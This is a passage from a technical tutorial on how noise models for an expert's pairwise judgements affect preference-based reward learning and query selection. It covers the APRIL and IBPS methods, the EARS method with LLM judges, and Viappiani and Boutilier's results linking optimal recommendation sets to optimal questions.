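The difference between the models is easier to see in logarithms. The posterior is a product of factors, so its logarithm is a sum, and each answer lowers a candidate's unnormalised log posterior by −ln P(answer | w). The next table shows this reduction for a candidate that disagrees with the answer, again with γ = 5/M, which is 10 when M = 0.5.

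| Size of margin, as a multiple of M | Ridge | Logistic | Constant 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 2.57 | 2.58 | 2.30 |
| 0.75 | 4.07 | 3.77 | 2.30 |
| 0.9 | 5.96 | 4.51 | 2.30 |
| 1 | infinite | 5.01 | 2.30 |
| 2 | infinite | 10.00 | 2.30 |

The ridge and logistic models give similar penalties for a mistaken judgement until the size of the margin, z, reaches about three quarters of M. Beyond that, the chance of a mistake under the ridge model shrinks roughly as (1−z/M)²/4, so the ridge penalty rises steeply and becomes infinite at z = M.

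The logistic loss grows almost in proportion to the margin, at a rate of γ. It is always finite but has no upper limit, so a large enough mistake can outweigh any fixed number of correct answers. The Gaussian loss grows roughly with the square of the margin, and with σ = 0.35M it reaches about 19 at 2M. Only the differences in loss between candidates matter. In the large mistake above, the answer adds 6.20 to B's loss and 4.02 to C's, and the difference of 2.18 multiplies the odds of C against B by 8.9. B's loss is larger because the expert's true weights put the two trajectories further apart.

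Under the constant-rate model, a disagreement adds 2.30 to a candidate's loss and an agreement adds 0.11, so one answer can change the odds between two candidates by a factor of nine at most. A correct answer that separates the same two candidates cancels a mistaken one. This makes the model robust to slips such as touching the wrong sensor, but it fits close calls poorly, because an expert errs on those nearly half the time. The mistake in judgement 3 multiplies the odds of A against B by 3.2 under the ridge model, but by nine under the constant-rate model, which treats a near-tie as no harder to judge than an obvious difference.

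A learner could combine the two by assuming that the expert mostly follows the ridge curve but answers at random in a small share ε of cases. The factor would then be (1−ε)P(z) + ε/2, which never drops below ε/2. With ε = 2%, the large mistake would leave A with 0.184, B with 0.467 and C with 0.349, so B would still lead. The IBPS formula has no such term, so it protects against a large mistake only if the designer sets M above any margin at which the expert could err. A designer worried about sensor errors would have to set M above every possible margin.

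### APRIL's accidental tolerance

APRIL has no noise model, but its method of calculation does allow for some mistakes. Averaging over the set of all vectors that agree with every answer is intractable with many features, so Akrour and colleagues replaced the centre of the set with the centre of the largest ball that fits inside it, and found that centre with a ranking support vector machine (SVM), the single-vector fit from the method before APRIL:

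minimise F(w) = ½‖w‖² + C × (sum of all ξ_i), where ⟨w, preferred − other⟩ ≥ 1 − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

The slack ξ_i is how far the preferred trajectory's lead falls short of 1 in judgement i. The vector w can have any length here, and the constant C, which was set to 100, determines how heavily slack is penalised.

On the example, this fit gives w = (6, 8) after the two correct judgements, which points exactly in the direction of B and needs no slack. After the small mistake in judgement 3, it gives (3, −1), which is much closer to A, because the two contradictory answers cancel and judgement 2 alone determines the direction. After the correction in judgement 4, the fit returns to (6, 8). So the SVM can still give an answer when a contradiction would leave the exact set empty, and in effect it takes a majority vote on the repeated pair.

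The mistake does more harm to the choice of the next behaviour. To score a new trajectory u against the best so far, u_t, APRIL fits the SVM twice, once as though the expert had preferred u and once as though she had preferred u_t:

score(u) = ⟨w⁺,u⟩/F(w⁺) + ⟨w⁻,u_t⟩/F(w⁻)

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the two fitted vectors. The inverse of F is a proxy for the probability of each answer, since an answer that conflicts with earlier ones makes F larger. A policy's score is the average over the trajectories it may produce.

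Suppose that after judgement 2 the learner considers showing the first pair again. F would be 50 for "better" and 205 for "worse", so "better" gets about four times the weight. After the mistake in judgement 3, the same two values are 250 and 210. Two opposite answers about one pair need a total slack of at least 2, which contributes at least 200 to every later value of F. This is much larger than the ordinary differences between the two fits, so the learner gives the answers nearly equal weight even where its other evidence clearly favours one.

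Akrour and colleagues never tested the effect of a mistaken judgement, because the simulated experts in their experiments made no mistakes. In an artificial ranking problem with 10 to 100 dimensions, the expert ranked points by a hidden vector, and the SVM score did nearly as well as an estimate of the exact criterion from 10,000 sampled vectors. On two benchmark tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing doses for a cancer patient, APRIL caught up with inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 comparisons. The cancer task included random noise in the patient's response to treatment, but not in the expert's judgement. Akrour and colleagues left robustness to wrong rankings for later work.

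### Regret and wrong answers

Elicitation methods that aim to minimise regret make the same assumption as APRIL's exact definition. Viappiani and Boutilier describe a recommender that keeps the set of all utility weights consistent with the user's choices. With linear utility and bounded weights, this set is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each answer cuts off part of it. The recommender assigns no probabilities to the remaining weights. For each option, it finds the weights in the set under which that option falls furthest short of the best one available. It then recommends the option for which this largest shortfall, or maximum regret, is smallest.

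This gives the user a guarantee that a posterior cannot. The true loss is never larger than the regret, as long as the true weights are still in the polytope. The guarantee fails for the learner that became certain of A after a wrong first answer. Suppose it must choose between trajectories with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). It picks the first and computes a regret of zero. Under the expert's true weights B, the first has utility 0.6 and the second 0.8, so the real loss is 0.2. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that regret-based elicitation does not directly account for noise, and they analyse noisy answers only for the Bayesian version.

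### When hard constraints are worth the risk

If the answers are reliable, treating them as hard constraints makes learning much faster. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) study a learner that can construct any pair for comparison. The utility weights are non-negative and add up to one. If no answer is mistaken, the learner can run a binary search along each dimension, and the number of questions grows only as m log(√m/ε), where m is the number of features and ε is the tolerated error in the weights. With ten features and ε = 0.1, this takes four or five halvings in each of nine dimensions, or about 40 questions.

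When the expert can err, one answer no longer justifies a cut, so the algorithm repeats each question many times and takes the majority answer. The number of repetitions needed depends on how often the expert is right when the margin is ε/√(m−1), which is 0.033 here. With logistic noise and γ = 10, she is right 58% of the time. The proof then requires about 2,700 repetitions per question for 99% confidence in one majority. This bound is loose, since about 200 would be enough at that margin, but even 200 is far more than an expert would tolerate. A Bayesian learner doesn't need these repetitions because it can move to the next question without settling the last one.

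Noise can also be informative. Ge and colleagues point out that when one option is better on every feature, an error-free answer doesn't help distinguish between non-negative weights, since all of them predict it. If the expert's error rate is a known function of the utility margin between the options, the frequency of her mistakes reveals that margin, which depends on the weights. Treating each judgement as a hard constraint discards this information.

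*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* combines both approaches in a method called EARS. Two copies of a large language model (LLM), one acting as the stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, first agree on a small set of features and a plausible range for each. The learner then makes up trajectories by drawing feature values at random from those ranges, so it never runs a policy in the real environment. It shows pairs that differ in at most two features to make them easier to judge.

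When answers are assumed to be noiseless, EARS uses a linear program to look for any weight vector that scores the preferred trajectory higher in every answer, by at least a tiny tolerance, with each weight between −1 and 1. When EARS assumes noise, it fits the weights by maximum likelihood using a logistic curve, so a wrong answer adds a finite penalty.

The paper tested EARS on pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two true reward functions for each. It scored the learned reward by how well its ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the true ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On the traffic reward that depends only on average speed, 1,000 noiseless answers and 2,000 noisy ones both gave 0.90, with a standard error of 0.09 over three runs. On the pandemic and insulin tasks, 2,000 noisy answers gave scores from 0.71 to 0.94. The simulated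 expert's mistakes came from the same logistic curve that EARS fitted, scaled so that the expert would judge the average pair of real trajectories correctly 90% of the time. The equal traffic scores don't mean that noise is harmless, because the learner given noisy answers had the right noise model and twice as many answers.

The paper argues for hard constraints when an LLM gives the answers, because the logistic curve was meant to describe people and it's not obvious that an LLM errs in the same way. With an LLM judging from a description that a careful person might write, EARS scored 0.85 on one of the insulin rewards, compared with 0.27 for an LLM that wrote the reward function directly. On one of the traffic rewards, EARS did worse than the direct method. An LLM that misreads the description could be consistently wrong, and the linear program would fit its answers without difficulty.

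EARS asks the LLM each question three times and takes the majority, which suggests that a single answer isn't reliable enough. If each answer were wrong 5% of the time, independently, the majority would still be wrong about seven times in 1,000 questions. An expert who is right 99.9% of the time has a 97% chance of getting through 30 questions without a mistake, but only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000. Hard constraints are a reasonable risk for a short run with a very reliable expert. In a long run with few features, a mistake is likely, but it's also likely to leave the linear program without a solution, so the designer finds out.

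The learner's choice of questions can delay that discovery. In its noiseless version, EARS computes the smallest and largest margins that the remaining vectors give a pair, and treats the pair as uninformative if both margins have the same sign. Once the expert has answered a question, every remaining vector agrees with her answer, so the learner won't ask it again unless it has run out of pairs on which the vectors disagree. In the running example, it would have had no reason to show the first pair again, even if her answer had been wrong.

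## Choosing product sets when answers may be wrong

To choose its next question, a learner must score how useful each possible pair of trajectories would be. IBPS takes its scoring criterion from research on recommender systems, which suggest products to shoppers. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) studied a system that shows a user a set of products and asks which one she prefers. They covered the subject at greater length in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020). A set of two products corresponds to a pair of trajectories that a robot's expert compares.

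The user may buy the product she picks, so the set should contain something she would like. Her pick also gives the system evidence about her weights, which improves its later recommendations. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that, if she never errs, the best set to recommend is also the best question to ask. This is surprising because products that are safe to recommend tend to be ones she is already known to like, so one would expect her pick to reveal little about her weights.

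### Two values for the same set

Each product x is a list of features with utility ⟨w,x⟩, and EU(x) is the average of that utility over the system's current belief p(w). The expected utility of selection (EUS) values a pair by the product that the user picks from it:

EUS(x, y) = P(x picked) × EU(x | x picked) + P(y picked) × EU(y | y picked)

Here EU(x | x picked) is the expected utility of x after the system has updated its belief on the user's choice of x. The expected posterior utility (EPU) has the same form, but it allows the system to recommend any product in the catalogue after the answer:

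EPU(x, y) = P(x picked) × max over all v of EU(v | x picked) + P(y picked) × max over all v of EU(v | y picked)

EPU is the ideal measure of a single question because it is the expected quality of the recommendation the system will make after hearing the answer. Subtracting the best expected utility available without asking gives the question's expected value of information. If neither answer would change the recommendation, that value is zero, even if the system would learn a lot about w. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* that criteria based on information gain still give credit for such answers.

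EPU looks only one question ahead. A system that planned a whole sequence of questions could do better, but Viappiani and Boutilier consider that calculation impractical for all but trivial problems.

Even looking only one step ahead, EPU takes a lot of computation. For each pair, the system must update its belief once per possible answer and search the whole catalogue for the new best product each time. A catalogue of 187 products contains 17,391 pairs, so this takes 34,782 searches. EUS avoids these searches because it values only the products in the pair. In timings Viappiani and Boutilier published in 2011, finding the best set among 187 products took 1,815 seconds with EPU and 405 seconds with EUS. With 506 products, it took two weeks with EPU and two days with EUS.

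EUS becomes simpler still if the user never errs. By Bayes' rule, P(x picked) × p(w | x picked) equals P(x picked | w) × p(w), so we can rewrite EUS as one average over the current belief:

EUS(x, y) = ∫ [P(x picked | w)⟨w,x⟩ + P(y picked | w)⟨w,y⟩] p(w) dw

An unerring user picks the better product with probability 1, so the bracket reduces to the larger of the two utilities:

EUS_NL(x, y) = ∫ max(⟨w,x⟩, ⟨w,y⟩) p(w) dw

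A system that represents its belief with particles can compute this noiseless criterion by taking the larger utility under each particle and averaging the results.

### Four laptops and two kinds of user

Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate the criterion with a laptop problem from Price and Messinger. Each laptop has a score for battery life and one for processor speed.

| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Expected utility |
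|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| x3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| x4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

The user is either a video editor, who cares only about speed, or a travelling executive, who cares only about battery life. The system gives each type probability one half. If it had to recommend a single laptop, it would choose one of the compromises, x2 or x3. The six pairs have quite different values.

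| Pair | EUS_NL |
|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 0.75 |
| x1, x3 | 0.8 |
| x1, x4 | 1 |
| x2, x3 | 0.6 |
| x2, x4 | 0.8 |
| x3, x4 | 0.75 |

The best pair is x1 and x4, because it contains the ideal laptop for each type. The worst pair consists of the two laptops with the highest individual scores. They are so alike that adding the second to the set raises its value by only 0.05.

All six pairs are equally good questions. An editor and an executive would answer any of them differently, so the system can identify the user from one answer and recommend her ideal laptop, which gives an EPU of 1. The best pair to recommend is therefore also one of the best questions, but other pairs that are just as good as questions can be poor recommendations.

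### Why the best recommendation is also the best question

The proof for pairs needs only one construction. Take any pair {x, y}. Let x′ be the product the system would recommend if the user picked x, and y′ the product it would recommend if she picked y. Write X for the set of weights under which x is better, and Y for the rest. If the user makes no mistakes,

EPU_NL(x, y) = ∫ over X of ⟨w,x′⟩ p(w) dw + ∫ over Y of ⟨w,y′⟩ p(w) dw

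Now suppose that the system offers x′ and y′ instead. Under every w the user takes the better of the two, so she gets at least ⟨w,x′⟩ when w is in X and at least ⟨w,y′⟩ when w is in Y. It follows that

EUS_NL(x′, y′) ≥ EPU_NL(x, y)

The value of the new pair as a recommendation is thus at least the value of the old pair as a question. We also know that EPU is never lower than EUS for the same pair, since the system can always recommend the product the user has just picked. If {x*, y*} is the pair with the highest EUS, then for any pair {x, y}

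EPU_NL(x, y) ≤ EUS_NL(x′, y′) ≤ EUS_NL(x*, y*) ≤ EPU_NL(x*, y*)

So no question is better than {x*, y*}. If x′ and y′ are the same product, the system can add any other product to complete the pair, because a user who never errs will choose it only if she prefers it.

The proof works for any belief and doesn't require utility to be linear. It assumes that the products in the question come from the same catalogue as the final recommendation, and that only one question remains. Putting {x*, y*} into the chain makes every term equal, so after the best question the system can simply recommend whichever product the user picked.

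Viappiani and Boutilier use this to solve the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch. The doors are three products, each equally likely to be the only one with utility 1, and the other two have utility 0. Every pair has an EUS of 2/3, so every pair is a best question. If the system asks about the two products the contestant did not choose, it should recommend the one the user prefers, which will be right two times in three. The host answers this question by opening the worse of the two doors, so the contestant should switch.

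### Finding a good pair quickly

The construction in the proof is also a search method, which Viappiani and Boutilier call query iteration. The system starts with a pair of products, replaces each one with the best recommendation if the user picks that product, and repeats until the pair's value stops rising. Starting from the two compromise laptops, an editor would pick x2 and an executive x3. The best recommendations after those answers are x1 and x4, so the search reaches the best pair in one step.

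The search can stop too early. If the system starts with only the product with the highest expected utility, the replacement step returns the same product, and the system has no question to ask. To avoid this, Viappiani and Boutilier start with that product, draw a random w from the belief, and add the best product under that w if it beats the first one.

Greedy choice is a slower alternative. The system takes the product with the highest expected utility, then adds the one that raises EUS most. If utilities are non-negative and answers are error-free, the resulting pair has at least 75% of the best possible EUS. This guarantee follows from submodularity, which means that a product adds no more EUS to a set than to any of its subsets. In the laptop example, greedy choice starts with x2 or x3 and ends with a pair whose EUS is 0.8, while the best pair has an EUS of 1.

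In the 2011 timings, both methods took about a second or less on the catalogues of 187 and 506 products. Commercial catalogues can contain millions of items. For these, Vendrov and colleagues treat the features of the items in a question as continuous, improve them by gradient ascent, and then substitute the nearest real items.

### A constant chance of error

Suppose that the user picks the worse of two products with probability β, whatever the margin. Under each w she gets the larger utility with probability 1−β and the smaller with probability β. The smaller utility is the sum of the two minus the larger, so averaging over the belief gives

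EUS_C(x, y) = (1−2β) × EUS_NL(x, y) + β × (EU(x) + EU(y))

The added term favours products that are good on average, since the user may take one by mistake. The difference between EUS_NL and EUS_C is β times the average size of the margin. With β = 0.1, the best laptop pair drops from 1 to 0.905. The two compromises differ by only 0.1 for either user, so they drop only from 0.6 to 0.59, which is still well below the best pair.

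Viappiani and Boutilier proved that the equivalence survives this kind of error, with one change. Among all sets of at most k products, the set with the highest EUS_C also has the highest EPU_C. The words "at most" are necessary because an extra product can now do harm. In another of their examples the user puts weight t on one feature and 1−t on another, with t uniform between 0 and 1. There are five products, here labelled F to K:

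| Product | Features | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| F | (0.35, 0.68) | 0.515 |
| G | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.55 |
| H | (0, 0.75) | 0.375 |
| J | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| K | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.4 |

With β = 0.1, offering G alone is worth 0.55, while offering G and K together is worth 0.543, because K is rarely the better choice and the user sometimes picks it by mistake.

The theorem compares EUS_C with EPU_C, so it doesn't justify leaving β out of the calculation. In this example the noiseless criterion chooses F and J, which is also the best pair at β = 0.1. Above β = 0.16, F and G have a higher EUS_C. At β = 0.2 it is 0.610 for F and G and 0.607 for F and J. The loss from choosing F and J is smaller if the pair serves only as a question, since EPU_C at the same β is 0.610 for F and G and 0.609 for F and J. After a wrong answer the system can still recommend a product other than the one the user picked,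 and its update allows for the possibility of error.

Those losses are tiny, but the constant-error model does not guarantee that they stay small. The loss from a wrong pick grows with the margin while its probability stays the same, so only the range of utilities in the catalogue can limit the loss.

### Logistic errors

With logistic noise, large mistakes are rare enough to limit the expected loss. At a margin of size z the user picks the worse product with probability 1/(1+e^(γz)) and loses z when she does, so her expected loss is

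loss(z) = z / (1+e^(γz))

The expected loss is small when two options are nearly tied, because choosing the worse one loses little utility, and when one is clearly better, because a mistake is unlikely. Viappiani and Boutilier give three examples with γ = 3. The expected loss is 0.005 when the utilities are 1 and 0.99, and 0.047 when they are 1 and 0. The largest of the three, 0.089, is for the intermediate case, where the utilities are 0.66 and 0.33.

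To find the maximum, we set the derivative to zero, which gives (γz − 1)e^(γz) = 1 and so γz ≈ 1.279. At that margin the user errs with probability 0.22 and her expected loss is 0.279/γ. This is the worst case whatever the system believes, because averaging the loss over a belief cannot take it above its maximum. Therefore

EUS_NL(x, y) − 0.279/γ ≤ EUS_L(x, y) ≤ EUS_NL(x, y)

where the subscript L stands for logistic noise. A utility difference of 0.279/γ is so slight that the same user would misjudge it 43% of the time.

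The equivalence is no longer exact, but we can use this limit to show that a system may choose its question as though the user never erred. After a noisy answer to any pair {x, y}, the system recommends either x′ or y′. Under each w, the expected utility of that recommendation is a mixture of ⟨w,x′⟩ and ⟨w,y′⟩, which cannot exceed the larger of them. So EPU_L(x, y) is at most EUS_NL(x′, y′), and that is at most the highest EUS_NL of any pair. The pair with the highest EUS_NL loses no more than 0.279/γ to noise, and its value as a question is at least its value as a recommendation. It is therefore within 0.279/γ of the best possible question:

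EPU_L(noiseless choice) ≥ best EPU_L − 0.279/γ

The pair with the highest EUS_L has the same guarantee. The argument works for any noise model that limits the expected loss from a pick. Akrour and colleagues proved a similar bound for the ridge model.

Later research on optimisation from people's comparisons uses this result. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) proves the equivalence for pairs when the belief is over whole utility functions, and adds a lower bound for noisy comparisons. *qEUBO* (2023) covers larger sets and obtains the same constant for logistic noise.

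The usefulness of the guarantee depends on how much the system can gain by asking a question. The next table gives the values of three pairs from the five-product example. Without asking a question, the system would recommend G, which has an expected utility of 0.55.

| Pair | EUS_NL | EUS_L, γ = 10 | EPU_L, γ = 10 | EUS_L, γ = 1 | EPU_L, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, G | 0.662 | 0.647 | 0.653 | 0.555 | 0.555 |
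| F, J | 0.674 | 0.662 | 0.662 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| H, J | 0.661 | 0.651 | 0.662 | 0.502 | 0.570 |

At γ = 10, the best question raises expected utility by 0.112, and the bound of 0.028 guarantees that the noiseless choice achieves about three quarters of that gain. The noiseless choice, F and J, actually ties for best. At γ = 1, the user answers wrongly more than a quarter of the time, even when one option has utility 1 and the other 0. The best question then raises expected utility by only 0.020, and the bound of 0.279 guarantees nothing because it is larger than this gain. F and J achieve half of the gain.

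At γ = 1, allowing for noise in EUS gives a worse question than ignoring it. EUS_L is highest for F and G because both are decent products to pick by mistake, but asking about that pair gains only 0.005. The best question is H and J, the pair that differs most, even though it is the worst of the three to buy from. EUS_L counts the utility a shopper loses through wrong picks. A robot's expert has no such loss, so the relevant noisy criterion for her is EPU_L. Adding a noise model to EUS is therefore not necessarily an improvement, though we cannot tell from one small example how often it makes the question worse.

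Leaving the noise out also helps computationally, because EUS_L isn't submodular and the greedy guarantee doesn't apply to it directly. Viappiani and Boutilier instead apply greedy choice to EUS_NL and subtract the noise bound, which guarantees at least 75% − 0.279/(γ × best EUS_NL) of the best possible value under logistic noise. In the five-product example with γ = 10, this is about 71%. The guarantee is weak because it is a percentage of total utility, and recommending G without asking anything already achieves 83% of the best EPU_L.

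### Simulations with noisy answers

Viappiani and Boutilier first measured how much logistic noise reduces EUS by computing EUS_NL − EUS_L for every pair of items in three catalogues. These were a synthetic set of 81 products, a database of 187 student rentals with ten features each, and the Boston housing data, with 506 homes and 14 features. At γ = 10, where the bound is 0.028, the average loss was 0.009 for the synthetic products and the rentals, and 0.003 for the Boston homes. The largest loss for any pair of rentals was 0.024. The bound is therefore nearly tight for some real pairs, but it is three to ten times the average loss.

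Noise also affects how many products are worth showing. After five preference statements about the rentals, the EUS of greedy sets rose until there were eight products and then slowly fell. With error-free answers it can only rise as the set grows. (The paper's text gives γ as 0.33 for this test, but the figure caption gives 1.5.)

They then simulated conversations with users whose weights were random and whose answers had logistic noise, at γ = 20 for "low" noise and γ = 5 for "high" noise. The system kept its belief as 50,000 particles and used the response model to update them, but the greedy method chose its questions as though the answers would be free of errors. IBPS also models noise when updating its belief but not when choosing questions. After each answer, they measured true regret, the utility of the user's best product minus that of the product the system would recommend. They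 averaged each result over 20 simulated users.

On the rentals, with three products per question, the noiseless greedy method found the best product after about five questions at low noise and about 12 at high noise. Query iteration with a sampled start needed eight questions at low noise and ten at high noise. On the Boston homes, with two products per question, every deliberate method brought regret close to zero within ten questions at low noise. At high noise, the greedy method's average regret fell considerably but was still above zero when the simulation ended after 30 questions. The method found the best home in most runs but got stuck on a worse one in a few. Query iteration did well in the same test.

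Ignoring noise may not have caused the runs to stall, since greedy choice is itself an approximation and Viappiani and Boutilier don't say whether query iteration used the noise model to choose its questions. A direct test would be to run the same search with and without noise in the criterion. They mention such experiments only in passing, saying that optimising EUS_L gave no advantage, and publish no figures. They also didn't test a system that maximised EPU_L, the criterion that the noiseless one replaces. The "high" noise was fairly mild too, because at γ = 5 a user misjudges a utility difference of 1 only seven times in a thousand. They concluded from the Boston runs that the guarantees for greedy choice may not be enough in practice, and recommended more research on query iteration.

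## Choosing the robot's next behaviour with a noiseless criterion

A recommender system picks its products from a catalogue, but a robot has to search through every policy it could run. IBPS and *Programming by Feedback* keep that search manageable by assuming that the expert will judge the next pair correctly. They score a new trajectory u against the best one so far, u_t, with the noiseless criterion, which for this pair is

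EUS_NL(u, u_t) = EU(u_t) + ∫ max(z, 0) p(w) dw, where z = ⟨w,u−u_t⟩

The belief p(w) in this formula is the posterior from the ridge model, which allows for a mistake in each of the expert's past answers. After the mistaken third judgement in the three-candidate example, the expert's true weights B still have a probability of 0.411, so they influence what the learner shows next. The learner treats only the next answer as error-free, and it applies the ridge model to that answer too after receiving it.

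EU(u_t) does not depend on u, so the learner looks for the trajectory with the largest expected improvement over u_t. Weights w under which u is worse than u_t contribute zero improvement, because an expert who makes no mistakes would keep u_t. A trajectory that nearly ties with u_t under every likely w gets a low score. The learner therefore tends to avoid near ties, which experts most often misjudge, even though the criterion contains no noise model.

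### What a wrong pick can cost

As with logistic noise, the expert's expected loss is the margin times the probability of a mistake:

loss(z) = z(1 − P(z))

The difference between EUS_NL and EUS_N is the average of this loss over the posterior. With x = z/M and the formula for the averaged ridge curve, the loss for x between 0 and 1 becomes

loss = (M/2)(x − x² + x² ln x)

Above x = 1 it is zero, because the expert cannot err there. To find the maximum, we set the derivative to zero:

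1 − x + 2x ln x = 0

One solution is x = 1, where the loss is zero. The other is x ≈ 0.285. At that margin the expert errs with probability (1−x)/4, or about 0.18, and her expected loss is

L = x(1−x)M/4 ≈ M/19.64

For M = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, L is 0.0127, 0.0255 and 0.0509.

| z/M | Probability of a mistake | Expected loss, as a multiple of M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.400 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.335 | 0.033 |
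| 0.285 | 0.179 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 | 0.038 |
| 0.75 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Likely mistakes cost little and costly mistakes are unlikely. The average loss over the posterior has the same limit, so for every pair

EUS_NL − L ≤ EUS_N ≤ EUS_NL

The loss equals L only if the learner is certain that the margin is 0.285M in one direction or the other, which Akrour and colleagues call a degenerate case.

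L is this small partly because IBPS averages over the expert's threshold. If her threshold were always M, her expected loss would reach M/8 at a margin of M/2, about two and a half times L. The exact shape of the noise curve matters less, since the logistic and Gaussian curves that match the ridge curve at M/2 have maximum losses of 0.056M and 0.059M.

### From the bound to a guarantee about questions

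For a robot's expert, the criterion that matters is EPU_N, the value of a pair as a question. If q is the pair with the highest EUS_NL of all pairs, then

EPU_N(q) ≥ EUS_N(q) ≥ EUS_NL(q) − L ≥ EPU*_N − L

where EPU*_N is the value of the best possible question. The middle inequality is the bound on the expert's loss. The other two hold for any noise model, by the same argument as for logistic noise: a pair is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a recommendation, and no question to a fallible expert is worth more than the highest EUS_NL.

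In the 2013 paper, Akrour and colleagues proved a slightly different theorem, that the highest EUS_N of any pair is within L of EPU*_N, but the pair with the highest EUS_N need not be the one their learner shows. The sentence introducing the theorem reverses the inequality, though the theorem and its proof are correct. In the 2014 paper, Akrour and colleagues placed EPU*_N between EUS*_NL − L and EUS*_NL + L, where EUS*_NL is the highest noiseless score. The L in the upper bound is unnecessary because EPU*_N never exceeds EUS*_NL.

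For logistic noise, the proof in *qEUBO* does apply to the pair that the noiseless criterion selects, and the same steps work for the ridge model. The proof also gives a stronger result, with EPU*_N on the right-hand side replaced by EPU*_NL, the value of the best question to an expert who never errs. So even a perfect model of the next answer could not improve the choice of question by more than L in that round.

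### Why the update needs the noise model

The learner can safely ignore noise when choosing a question but not in the update, because the errors combine differently. It computes its criterion afresh in every round, so a poor score in one round does not carry over to the next. At worst, ignoring noise in the criterion leads to a less useful question, whose value is at most L below the best.

Each update multiplies the belief in a candidate by a factor that depends on the expert's answer, and a belief that reaches zero stays there. Suppose the expert errs on one comparison in ten. If the learner treated every answer as certain, its belief in the true weights would still be above zero after 20 answers only 12% of the time. The learner could then return a policy that is poor under the true weights, and further questions would not correct it, so no bound like L applies.

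The two calculations also use the noise model differently. The learner needs only the expected loss from a wrong pick to score a pair, and that loss is small at every margin. To interpret an answer, however, it needs the ratio of the answer's probabilities under different candidate utilities, and assuming that the expert never errs can turn a ratio of three to one into an infinite one.

### A sequence of ordinary reinforcement-learning problems

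The noiseless criterion is still not linear in u, because the region of weights that prefer u changes with u. Once we hold that region fixed, though, the criterion becomes linear, and maximising a linear utility is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Akrour and colleagues use this to build a search out of standard parts:

1. Draw a weight vector w_0 from the posterior.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find the policy that is best under w_k, starting with k = 0.
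3. Compute that policy's average feature vector, ū_k.
4. Find all the weight vectors that prefer ū_k to u_t, and average them in proportion to their posterior probability. The result is w_{k+1}.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new weights until the policy stops improving.

This is Viappiani and Boutilier's query iteration, except that a reinforcement-learning step replaces the catalogue search and one member of the pair is held fixed.

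The score cannot fall from one round to the next. Let R_k be the region of weights that prefer ū_k to u_t. Then

EUS_NL(ū_k, u_t) = ∫ over R_k of ⟨w,ū_k⟩ p(w) dw + ∫ outside R_k of ⟨w,u_t⟩ p(w) dw

The next policy maximises average utility over R_k, so replacing ū_k with ū_{k+1} cannot reduce the first integral. The new sum uses ū_{k+1} for every w in R_k and u_t for every w outside it. An unerring expert would instead choose the better of the two under each w, which cannot lower the total and gives EUS_NL(ū_{k+1}, u_t).

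This proof depends on the sharp boundary of R_k. If the learner instead weighted each w in step 4 by the ridge probability of a "better" answer, the score could drop by as much as L in one round. The 2014 paper describes w_{k+1} as the posterior mean after a hypothetical "better" answer, but its proof works only if the learner treats that answer as error-free.

We can follow the search in the three-candidate example. After two correct judgements, the belief is 0.224 in A = (1, 0), 0.569 in B = (0.6, 0.8) and 0.207 in C = (0, 1), with M = 0.5. Suppose that u_t = (0.5, 0.6) and that the robot has four other policies, each of which produces the same trajectory every time.

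| Policy | Features | Expected utility | EUS_NL with u_t | EUS_N with u_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.641 | 0.770 | 0.755 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| 3 | (0.35, 0.9) | 0.794 | 0.827 | 0.804 |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.95) | 0.686 | 0.775 | 0.764 |

If the learner draws C first, policy 4 is best under C. Policy 4 has higher utility than u_t under both B and C, so the learner averages those two vectors, and policy 3 is best under the average. Policy 3 also has higher utility than u_t under both B and C, so the average stays the same and the search stops at a score of 0.827. If the learner draws B first, it finds policy 3 immediately.

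If it draws A, it gets policy 1. Policy 1 scores higher than u_t only under A, so the next average is A again and the search is stuck at 0.770. This happens in 22% of searches here, so the learner restarts from several draws of w_0 and keeps the best result. It used 50 starting vectors in the trial with a physical robot. In the 2014 experiments, Akrour and colleagues used ten restarts, each taking fewer than ten rounds.

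Allowing for noise lowers every score in the table but does not change their order. The reductions for policies 2 and 3 are 0.025 and 0.023, so they almost cancel when the learner compares the two. The bound alone does not rule out a reversal of these two policies, because their noiseless scores differ by slightly less than L.

### Policies with variable trajectories

On a real robot, one policy can produce many trajectories, so its score should be the average of EUS_NL over all of them. The search instead uses the score of the average trajectory. By Jensen's inequality, this is never higher than the average score, because the larger of two utilities is a convex function of u. The learner therefore maximises a lower bound on the average score, and computing that bound takes only one average over the posterior.

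The bound can be far too low for an erratic policy. If a policy's two equally likely trajectories have margins of 0.4 and −0.4 over u_t, its average trajectory offers no improvement, but showing the expert one of them at random would improve on u_t by 0.2 on average if the expert picks correctly. IBPS partly corrects for this by sampling trajectories from the policies it has found and ranking the policies by their average score. But it then shows the expert a single new trajectory, which may be uninformative. Akrour and colleagues suggest that the robot could instead record its private attempts and show the most informative one.

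Even this lower bound would fail with the noisy criterion. Under the ridge model, the expected utility of the expert's pick is not convex when the margin is between about 0.61M and M, so Jensen's inequality does not apply there.

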